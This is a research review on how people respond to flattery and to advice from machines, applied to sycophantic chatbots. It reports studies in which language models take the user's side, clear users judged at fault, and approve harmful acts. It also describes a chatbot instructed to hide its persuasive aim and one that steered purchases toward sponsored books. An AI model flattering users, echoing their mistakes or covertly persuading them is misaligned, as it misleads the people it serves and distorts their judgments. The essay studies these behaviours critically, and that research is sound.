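Campbell and Kirmani take this as evidence that people form an impression in two steps. First, they automatically infer that a salesperson who says something nice is nice. The second step, correcting that impression for a possible motive, takes effort, so a busy person may never do it.

Real shoppers were more suspicious than this account predicts. In *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, Main, Dahl and Darke (2007) had clerks at a kiosk flatter some customers before they bought sunglasses and others afterwards, while other customers got only friendly conversation. All 102 participants rated the clerk's trustworthiness after buying, as Ray (2007) recounts in *Suspicious minds*. Flattery made customers trust the clerk less even when they had already paid and had nothing more to lose. The researchers call this the "sinister attribution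 error", which means suspecting others more than the situation warrants.

In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), the thesis behind this work, people who only read about a shopping trip also reacted too negatively to flattery after the purchase. Customers in a real shop distinguished even less between flattery before and after the purchase, and simply responded to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another field experiment, the flattery followed a negative evaluation, which ought to make a compliment look more honest, but customers responded only slightly better.

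The shoppers were suspicious of praise even in the middle of a transaction, which counts against the idea that busy people always take it at face value. Darke's explanation, in Ray's article, is that consumers have seen so much marketing that they distrust flattery by default, even when they can't identify a motive. If so, whether people trust a chatbot's praise depends heavily on whether they think of it as something like a salesperson.

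### How flattery works on people who see through it

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of HKUST tested flattery with an obvious motive. Participants read a leaflet that advertised a new department store and praised their sense of style, although its writer plainly knew nothing about them. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery intended to sell clothes.

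Chan and Sengupta distinguished between two attitudes to the store. The explicit attitude is a person's considered opinion after allowing for the store's motives, and the implicit attitude is an automatic reaction the person may not be aware of. To separate them, the researchers gave some participants five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, which left little time to correct a first reaction. The rest could take as long as they wanted. The hurried group gave far more positive ratings, even of the store's sincerity, according to HKUST's (2010) summary.

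In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store was picked by 54 percent of those who chose immediately and 80 percent of those who came back to choose three days later. The researchers had expected this increase because they thought people would find it harder to recall their considered opinion after a delay and would rely on their automatic reaction. If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, the 54 percent figure means that seeing through the flattery cancelled its advantage but didn't turn people against the store.

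According to a research magazine from HKUST, the researchers also asked 55 students for both hurried and considered ratings, then questioned them again three days later about the store and their plans to buy from it. The hurried ratings predicted whether people said they would shop there or join the store's club better than the considered ones did. The store was fictional, so nobody could buy anything, and the coupon is the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour.

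A further experiment gave participants bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinions got worse, but their automatic reactions didn't. In the same experiment, people who had written about one of their good qualities before reading the leaflet had a much weaker automatic reaction, while those who had written about something they wanted to change in themselves had a stronger one. This supports Vonk's view that flattery works because people like to think well of themselves. It also suggests that a chatbot's praise will have most effect on users who feel bad about themselves.

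The measurements don't quite prove that people held two attitudes at once. An opinion given in five seconds is hurried, but not necessarily unconscious. The change over three days could also be the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message for longer than they remember why they distrusted it. Under either explanation, a user who dismisses a chatbot's praise during the conversation may still like the business plan more by the end of the week, and an experiment that measures users' attitudes only right after the conversation will miss this.

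### Praise from a computer

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports an experiment on flattery by computers. In it, 41 people worked on a task with a computer and received praise they believed was sincere, praise they knew was meaningless, or neutral comments. Nass later described the experiment in *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*, a book introduction published online by the bookseller Powell's.

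The task was a version of Twenty Questions. The computer chose an animal, and the participant asked ten yes-or-no questions and then guessed. The computer never revealed whether the guess was right and commented only on the quality of the questions. Everyone who received praise got equally glowing comments, which called the questions "clever", "ingenious" or "highly insightful". The researchers told some of these participants that the comments were accurate and drew on years of research. They told the others that nobody had yet written the software for evaluating questions, so the comments would be random.

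Participants who knew the praise was meaningless still thought more highly of their own performance than those who received neutral comments did. They also felt happier, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise, and they considered the computer just as smart. When the researchers asked whether they had paid attention to the comments, they all said no, and one wrote that only an idiot would be influenced by them.

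Nass thought the experiment, if anything, understated the power of flattery, because a person's compliment might be sincere while this computer's obviously wasn't. But the design also made the flattery more likely to work. Participants got no feedback on their guesses, and it is hard to judge one's own questions, so the meaningless comments were the only evaluation they had. They knew the praise was empty, but the computer had nothing to gain from it, so they had no reason to think anyone was trying to manipulate them.

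The finding also needs replication, because each group had about 14 people. Eun-Ju Lee built on it with a task designed to test whether flattery makes people believe a computer. In Lee (2008), *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. In the second experiment of Lee (2010), *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, participants again found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers.

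The suspicion disappeared when participants had to do another task at the same time. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's account well, because the distracted participants apparently didn't think past their first, favourable impression. In Lee's other experiment, people who rely less on rational thinking were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, while people who rely more on it showed no such tendency. This fits the account less well, because if suspicion comes from careful thought, people who rely more on rational thinking should be more suspicious of flattery.

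Participants could like Fogg and Nass's computer without relying on it, because it made no claims for them to accept or reject. Lee's computer offered answers, and flattery made it more likeable but less persuasive. Newer research shows a similar pattern for friendliness, which is related to praise but distinct from it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people liked more personable AI better but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic.

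*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a related study from Nass's laboratory, reported that people rate a computer more favourably when it asks for the rating itself than when a different computer asks. The only replication attempt listed in one database, a 2020 study with robots, failed. Both this finding and the flattery finding rest on the idea that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people, so the failure casts some doubt on the flattery finding but doesn't refute it.

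Nobody seems to have closely repeated Fogg and Nass's experiment with a current chatbot, telling users in advance that its praise will be random. The nearest test of praise in these sources is *When Flattery Backfires*, which found that flattery by a brand's AI agent affected people's attitude to the brand and their intention to buy through the agent's warmth and its inauthenticity. Cheng (2025) reports experiments in which users became surer that they were right after language models gave sycophantic replies about personal conflicts, but a user who takes such a reply for an honest opinion would not suspect flattery.

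### Does a chatbot seem to want anything?

A chatbot appears to escape Jones's dilemma. It has no promotion to gain, and the company behind it depends on its customers as a whole but very little on any one of them. When it praises a user's poem, it usually isn't selling anything, so the compliment resembles one from a salesperson after the purchase. The user is also the target of the praise and is often busy with a task. On Campbell and Kirmani's account, these conditions should keep suspicion low.

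Users would be wrong to take a chatbot's lack of a motive as a sign of honesty. Motive is a useful clue with people because a person who wants nothing usually has no reason to praise a bad speech. But if training has made a chatbot praise 85 percent of bad speeches, its compliments are as uninformative as the ambitious employee's, whether or not it wants anything. Fogg and Nass's participants responded to praise even though the researchers had told them it was random.

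Main's shoppers are the best evidence against this prediction, because they distrusted flattery even when the clerk no longer had a motive to flatter them. Lee's participants also doubted a computer that had no obvious reason to manipulate them. People can evidently suspect praise because it sounds excessive or out of place, without working out what the flatterer might want.

The commercial motives of the companies that make chatbots are becoming more visible. Google extended advertising to its AI-generated search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). If users come to see a chatbot as a seller, they should treat its compliments as they would a sales clerk's. A 2026 study by Farmer and Harding gives some support for this. According to the summary in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And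 That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), the study found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans.

Two larger experiments, neither involving praise, disagree about how much difference a known motive makes. In one, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 6.3 points among participants who had first read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal. These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. Labelling the chatbot as AI changed nothing, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already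 knew.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that warning people had a much smaller effect when the motive was commercial. Participants chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. They picked a promoted book 61.2 percent of the time without a warning, and 55.5 percent of the time when they were warned and could see which books were sponsored. Since about 20 percent would have picked a promoted book anyway, the warning and labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence. That reduction could be due to chance, and even the largest reduction consistent with the data, roughly 30 percent, is well short of the halving in the policy experiment.

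The disclosures may explain the difference. People who read the chatbot's instructions learned that it was supposed to deceive them, whereas a "Sponsored" label is familiar from many websites. The participants also had different goals. Someone choosing a book may be happy with a promoted one if it sounds good, but someone discussing a policy has less reason to go along with a campaign. In both experiments, as in Chan and Sengupta's, much of the influence remained even though people knew about the motive.

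A commercial motive for praise is harder to notice than either of these. A company may benefit if compliments keep people subscribed, but a user who has just heard that their poem is beautiful sees no sponsored product or campaign. Campbell and Kirmani's results suggest that users will become suspicious mainly when praise comes just before an offer to sell them something, such as a more expensive plan. That suspicion could then spread. Ray describes another study by Darke, with Robin Ritchie, in which a deceptive advertisement made people distrust other companies' advertisements too, even 24 hours later. Similarly, a user who catches a chatbot flattering them to make a sale might begin to doubt what it said about the poem and what other chatbots say.

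## Whether advice from a machine is weighed differently

People may give advice more or less weight because a machine produced it, whatever they think of the machine's motives. Algorithm aversion means giving the same advice less weight when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. The best-known experiments on both predate ChatGPT, and their "algorithms" were simple formulas that turned data into a number. Differences in what participants knew and what they were choosing between explain most of the apparent disagreement among the results.

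### Losing confidence in an algorithm that makes mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast real outcomes and then decide whether to bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first of five studies, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates, using details from their applications such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers. Others saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

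The model was more accurate, missing by about 23 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by about 27. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. They were also less confident in it, averaging about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the others. Participants who had seen their own, larger mistakes did not become reliably less confident in themselves.

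In two of the other studies, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's advantage was much bigger on this task, with people's errors nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing its results still made people less willing to bet on it. In the last study, participants chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain the result. Of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 percent saw the model win. Even those who saw it win bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that compared these groups the difference could have been due to chance.

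One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take any mistake as a sign that something is badly wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this the "perfect automation schema". In the second airline study, participants with no experience of the task did expect a lot from the model. They thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves, but the true figures were 6 and 2. However, participants in the first airline study who had watched the model said afterwards that it had done about as well as they expected, so disappointment may not be the whole explanation.

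People also believed they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. On that view, a formula will repeat a mistake that a person might make only once. A chatbot that apologises and changes its answer when corrected appears to learn, so users might forgive it more readily than a fixed formula.

### Preferring an algorithm before it makes mistakes

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor system to test how people weigh advice when they haven't seen the advisor make mistakes. Everyone doing a given task got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people.

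| Task | People | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, mostly student sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

All four differences are statistically reliable. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in their estimates rose by 8.6 points out of 100 after algorithmic advice and by 4.5 after human advice. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected participants to favour the human advice.

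Participants may have been responding to an assumption that the algorithm had better data, rather than to the fact that the advice came from a machine. This is possible in the chart and dating experiments, where the description was little more than "an algorithm". It is less plausible in the first experiment, where participants read that both kinds of advice came from the estimates of people in an earlier study.

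Even people who show algorithm appreciation can give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. They should have adopted the algorithm's advice almost entirely and moved about halfway toward the person's. Instead they moved 34 percent of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 24 percent toward the person's, so they relied more on the algorithm but also fell further short of the best weight for it.

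Seventy American national security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, did not prefer algorithmic advice. They gave very little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, and they were less accurate than members of the public who had received the same algorithmic advice.

### What reconciles the experiments

The studies differ mainly in whether participants had seen the machine fail. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback, and they note that in the experiments on algorithm aversion, people who hadn't seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two sets of findings are therefore consistent, and the common claim that people distrust algorithms in general is a misreading of the aversion experiments.

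People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without showing any past performance, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88 percent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but the second group thought more highly of their own estimates than the first group did of another participant's.

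Even a general statement that the machine is imperfect may make people less willing to use it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants doing the airline task read that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47 percent chose it over their own forecasts. The gap between 47 and 66 percent is consistent with this idea, but the two figures come from separate experiments that differed in other ways.

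The same paper shows that people accept an imperfect model far more readily if they can change its answers. In one study, 288 people predicted students' scores on a mathematics test. When they had to accept the model's forecasts as they were, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A later study with 816 people found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Among those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 71 percent of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent of those allowed 5, and 68 percent of those allowed 2. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to use it again.

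Chatbot users can always object to an answer, and a sycophantic chatbot will often change it. A user who objects to "Canberra" as Australia's capital and gets "Sydney" has completely changed the chatbot's answer. If the finding carries over, this control should make people more willing to use the chatbot and more forgiving of it. In the experiments, the limits on adjustment kept people's forecasts close to the model's, so accepting the model made them more accurate. A chatbot that always gives in has no such limit, so its users may feel in control without becoming more accurate.

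Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants and conclude that people trust algorithms more on tasks that seem objective. One experiment, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, used four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked on the human version and 0.5 percent on the algorithm version. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent.

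This seems to conflict with the dating experiment in which people gave more weight to the algorithm. But those participants were predicting a stranger's reaction, a roughly factual question, and received the advice without asking for it. The people who saw the advertisements were deciding whether to seek advice about their own love lives. A person can be reluctant to consult a machine and still be influenced by its advice.

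The way a task is described can change how objective it seems and how much people rely on an algorithm for it. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. People relied on the algorithm more when the researchers described share prices as driven by numerical indicators (0.41) than by feelings and intuition (0.22). The gap almost vanished, at 0.40 and 0.36, among people who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Many people have now seen chatbots write poems or respond to a bad mood, so their reluctance to use machines for emotional questions has probably weakened.

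People still preferred human advice in 2025, at least when researchers asked them directly. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a survey in which people rated their preferences on ten topics from 0 (advice from AI) to 100 (advice from a human). The average was 63. People leaned toward AI only for technology and software, and their preference for human advice was strongest for dating and relationships.

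### What the meta-analyses find

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan's summary gives forecasting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting as examples of tasks where people prefer AI.

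Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of research on 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (0.21 standard deviations). They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. This average poorly predicts how people will respond to any particular chatbot because it combines many kinds of machines and questions.

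A third meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes people who must decide whether to follow advice from people who only evaluate it. People making a decision generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little personal relevance, while those only evaluating advice had no significant preference. Some recent experiments fit this distinction. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants had to agree or disagree with advice, and they took longer when it came from AI. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they were more cautious with AI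 advice.

Logg and colleagues' participants also had to act on the advice, and they favoured the algorithm. This is consistent with the meta-analyses, because guessing a stranger's weight has little personal relevance and needs no tailored advice. A quarrel with one's sister is personal and does need tailored advice, so this research predicts that people will prefer to discuss it with a human. However, most of the pooled studies compared human advice with AI advice in general and did not examine whether the advisor agreed with the user. A chatbot that repeats the user's account of the quarrel and takes their side will seem to have tailored its advice to them, which removes one of the main objections to asking a machine.

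### Moral advice from ChatGPT

Moral questions should be a hard test for machine advice, since they seem to call for human judgment. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this by asking 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, which recommended either pushing or not pushing, with or without an argument. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then judged it right to push.

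| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a large difference in every row, but neither the source nor the argument had a detectable effect. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their advisor but found the advice more plausible, although everyone in a given condition had read the same recommendation. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and afterwards find reasons for taking it.

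The influence may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the analysis left out participants who couldn't later identify the advice and its source, and people who barely noticed the advice are unlikely to have followed it. The dilemma is also far from everyday life, and participants gave no opinion of their own before reading the answer, so nobody can tell whose view it confirmed. Still, if arguments add so little, a chatbot might sway someone who is unsure whether to apologise to a sister just by saying "you did nothing wrong".

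### Live conversations with a chatbot

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisors in live text chats. The analysis covers 572 people, some of whom served as the human advisors. The others had entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. Those with an advisor gave a provisional answer before the discussion.

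People rated the AI advisors much more highly than the human ones. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI's advice as more convincing (5.01 against 3.45) and the AI as more rational (5.82 against 4.45) and more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35). Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

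The ratings don't show that people prefer machines as such, because the AI and the human advisors gave very different advice. Logg and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only the label. In this study, the AI wrote 525 words per conversation and the human advisors 65. The AI gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. The human advisors were strangers from an online panel with little reason to make an effort, so a friend or a professional might have done much better. Only 64 percent of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same when the researchers looked only at those people.

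The AI also affirmed the person's plan more often, in 87 percent of conversations compared with 47 percent for the human advisors, and never challenged it outright. This may help explain why it didn't change donations. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to the charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, which was much closer to users' own views and almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

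Maier and colleagues also measured how confident people were in their decisions. Confidence averaged 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 without advice. Confidence was higher with advice, as one would expect if advice reassured people, but the differences are too small to rule out chance. There is also no sign that AI advice reassured people more than human advice did.

People who felt that their advisor had agreed with and reassured them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. The researchers call this feeling of agreement and reassurance perceived sycophancy, but their measure doesn't distinguish an advisor who honestly approved of the plan from one who would have approved of any plan. The correlation also doesn't establish cause. People may find agreeable advisors less manipulative, in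 which case users will be less suspicious of an AI the more it flatters them, or suspicious people may notice more disagreement.

### How being a machine affects the value of agreement

People who think of machines as rational and objective may take a machine's agreement more seriously than a friend's, since friends often put kindness before honesty. In the two-option example used earlier, a user who is right 70 percent of the time would be 90 percent sure after a chatbot they believed to be independent agreed with them. If the chatbot echoed them nine times in ten, they should be only 71 percent sure.

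People rated the AI advisors as more rational, which is good evidence for the first step, but the evidence that agreement from a machine therefore counts for more is weak. In Maier and colleagues' data, perceived agreement correlated less strongly with trust for AI advisors (0.22) than for human ones (0.38). It also correlated less strongly with how convincing the advice seemed (0.11 for AI, 0.32 for humans). Neither difference is statistically reliable, but both run against the prediction. The AI advisors agreed so often that perceived agreement may have varied too little to reveal a link. A cleaner test gives people the same agreeable reply under a human label and an AI label, as Cheng and colleagues did in one of their experiments.

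Algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it make a few mistakes, can protect people from a sycophantic chatbot only if they notice its mistakes. Suppose a user who would get 70 of 100 questions right alone looks up the answer only when the chatbot contradicts them. An independent chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time will contradict this user 38 times. The user is wrong in 24 of those cases, and the chatbot is wrong in the other 14. They make the same mistake on six more questions, which the user never checks. A chatbot that always echoes the user makes 30 mistakes, and the user discovers none of them.

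In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, most of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, but they were still less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. If chatbot users react the same way, the independent chatbot's 14 visible mistakes will reduce their trust more than its 24 useful corrections increase it, even though a fair-minded user would notice that it was right in most of the disagreements. The sycophantic chatbot would have no visible mistakes, so algorithm aversion would drive people away from the more accurate chatbot.

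This protection depends on the chatbot agreeing with the user almost completely and on nobody else correcting the user. A landlord, a doctor or a failed exam can reveal a mistake that the user and the chatbot shared. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in the model over its mistakes but mostly kept confidence in themselves, even though their own mistakes were larger. If that pattern holds, the tenant who misread the lease will blame the chatbot more than themselves for the same misreading. No experiment described here tested a machine that repeated the user's own mistakes, so it is unknown how much trust users would lose in such a chatbot.

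## How users respond to agreeable AI in experiments

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people consult a chatbot designed to agree with them. Agreeable chatbots gained trust in some experiments and lost it in others. In one of the largest, people with opposite opinions moved closer together after talking to a chatbot that favoured their own views. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with, so each result should be read alongside its comparison.

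### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns, and counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. People approved 39 percent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48 percent higher. This appears to mean percentage points, since the chart labels it as the difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87 percent. The typical model took a clear position in only 885 replies, so these rates leave out the many that simply answered the question.

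The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged at fault. The models cleared the writer 51 percent of the time on average, so a favourable verdict from them is weak evidence that a user is in the right. If the readers were right, and a model cleared every user who was in the right, its approval would be only about twice as likely (1 / 0.51) for a user in the right as for one in the wrong. A user who started at even odds should then end up at most 66 percent sure. The 51 percent figure alone doesn't prove that the models lean toward the user, because a coin toss would clear half of the writers.

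When given 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47 percent of their clear replies. The Decoder's account of the study includes a milder case, in which a user asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

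According to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tested the models between March and August 2025. The newest was GPT-5, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken them all. More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 messages in which a user describes a decision and says which way they are leaning. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Favouring the user's side in this way is a weaker form of sycophancy than approving of a forged signature, since the model can still mention the other side.

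### Agreement about a personal quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had supported. They read either a supportive reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were with the supportive AI, on seven-point scales.

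| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, source label varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the supportive AI more than the critical one. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, they rated it 0.43 points higher on performance trust and 0.45 points higher on moral trust, on scales from 0 to 7. They also said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They called the two versions objective or fair about equally often.

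These results don't show what would have happened without the supportive AI, because nobody in the live chat experiment talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The supportive version may have convinced people that they were right, or the critical version may have convinced them that they were wrong. The difference in trust is also ambiguous, since people may simply distrust a machine that condemns them. The critical version wasn't an honest alternative either, because it condemned people whatever they had done, even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels.

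The experiment with source labels directly tests whether agreement has more influence when people think it comes from a machine. All the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. The label made no detectable difference to how right participants felt they were or to their willingness to make amends. According to PsyPost, participants generally trusted the advice more under the human label, so here too, greater trust did not bring a detectable increase in influence. Participants who saw the advisor as more objective were more strongly affected by its support. But they rated its objectivity after reading the verdict, and some may have called it objective because they liked what it said.

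Tone had no detectable effect on participants' judgments either, but it affected moral trust. When the replies had a neutral, machine-like style, participants gave the supportive one about 0.6 points more moral trust than the critical one. The regression estimates in the preprint imply that this advantage disappeared when both replies sounded like a close friend. The friendly tone raised moral trust in the critical reply and, if anything, slightly lowered it in the supportive one.

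### When praise makes agreement look insincere

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern when they varied agreement and praise separately. In their experiment, 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then argued only for that opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot gave many compliments and the other was formal and unemotional. Participants rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

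| | Formal tone | Complimentary tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's opinion | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| Keeps giving both sides | 3.71 | 4.03 |

Agreement made the formal chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. One man who talked to the formal, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed with him because he was "making good points". Twenty-six people who talked to the complimentary, agreeing version expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a human "yes man". This fits the research on flattery, in which people become suspicious when something brings a motive to mind. Compliments can make agreement that would otherwise pass for an honest opinion look like an attempt to please.

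The evidence that trust followed the same pattern is less direct. It comes from a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust, and participants rated both after the same conversation. Agreement and praise also favoured trust in some ways. People felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot agreed with them, and compliments made it feel more like a person. So it is hard to say whether the complimentary, agreeing chatbot lost trust overall or just gained less than it could have.

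The tone manipulation was also weak. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the formal ones 4.81, a small but statistically reliable difference. The formal chatbots avoided both praise and casual language, so informality could have contributed to the result.

Attitudes toward driverless cars didn't shift significantly overall, and most people moved by a point or less on a seven-point scale. Among people who began with a definite opinion, 73 percent of those who talked to the formal, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened that opinion, compared with 57 percent of those who talked to the formal, balanced one. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that the least conspicuous form of sycophancy may be the best at preserving people's opinions.

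### Agreement on factual questions

Factual questions give people a better chance of catching an agreeable chatbot. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment in which participants answered three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used a customised version of ChatGPT that agreed with whatever they said, and the other half used the ordinary version. All participants had to consult their chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. After each question, half of each group learned the correct answer.

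Of the 50 people with the ordinary version, 47 consulted it and gave its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. Even the lower figure may overstate reliance, because the agreeable version's answer was the participant's own. People who consulted it, dismissed the reply and kept their answer would still have counted as following it. The same problem makes the weight of advice undefined when an advisor agrees.

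Some participants noticed without feedback that the model was agreeing with them. Of the people who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeable version throughout, yet 15 of them said its replies were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. On a standard trust questionnaire, however, trust fell significantly only among people who had seen the correct answers (p = 0.0016). Among those who hadn't, the change could easily have been chance (p = 0.26). Carro doesn't report a direct comparison of the two changes, so the evidence that feedback mattered is only suggestive.

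This experiment also comes closest so far to testing how people respond when a machine repeats their own mistake. Trust fell, but by less than one point on each five-point item. Many participants thought the behaviour was abnormal and attributed it to the customised version or to the instructions they had been given. When asked whether they would keep using language models, 38 percent said they would under different conditions, such as with the ordinary ChatGPT.

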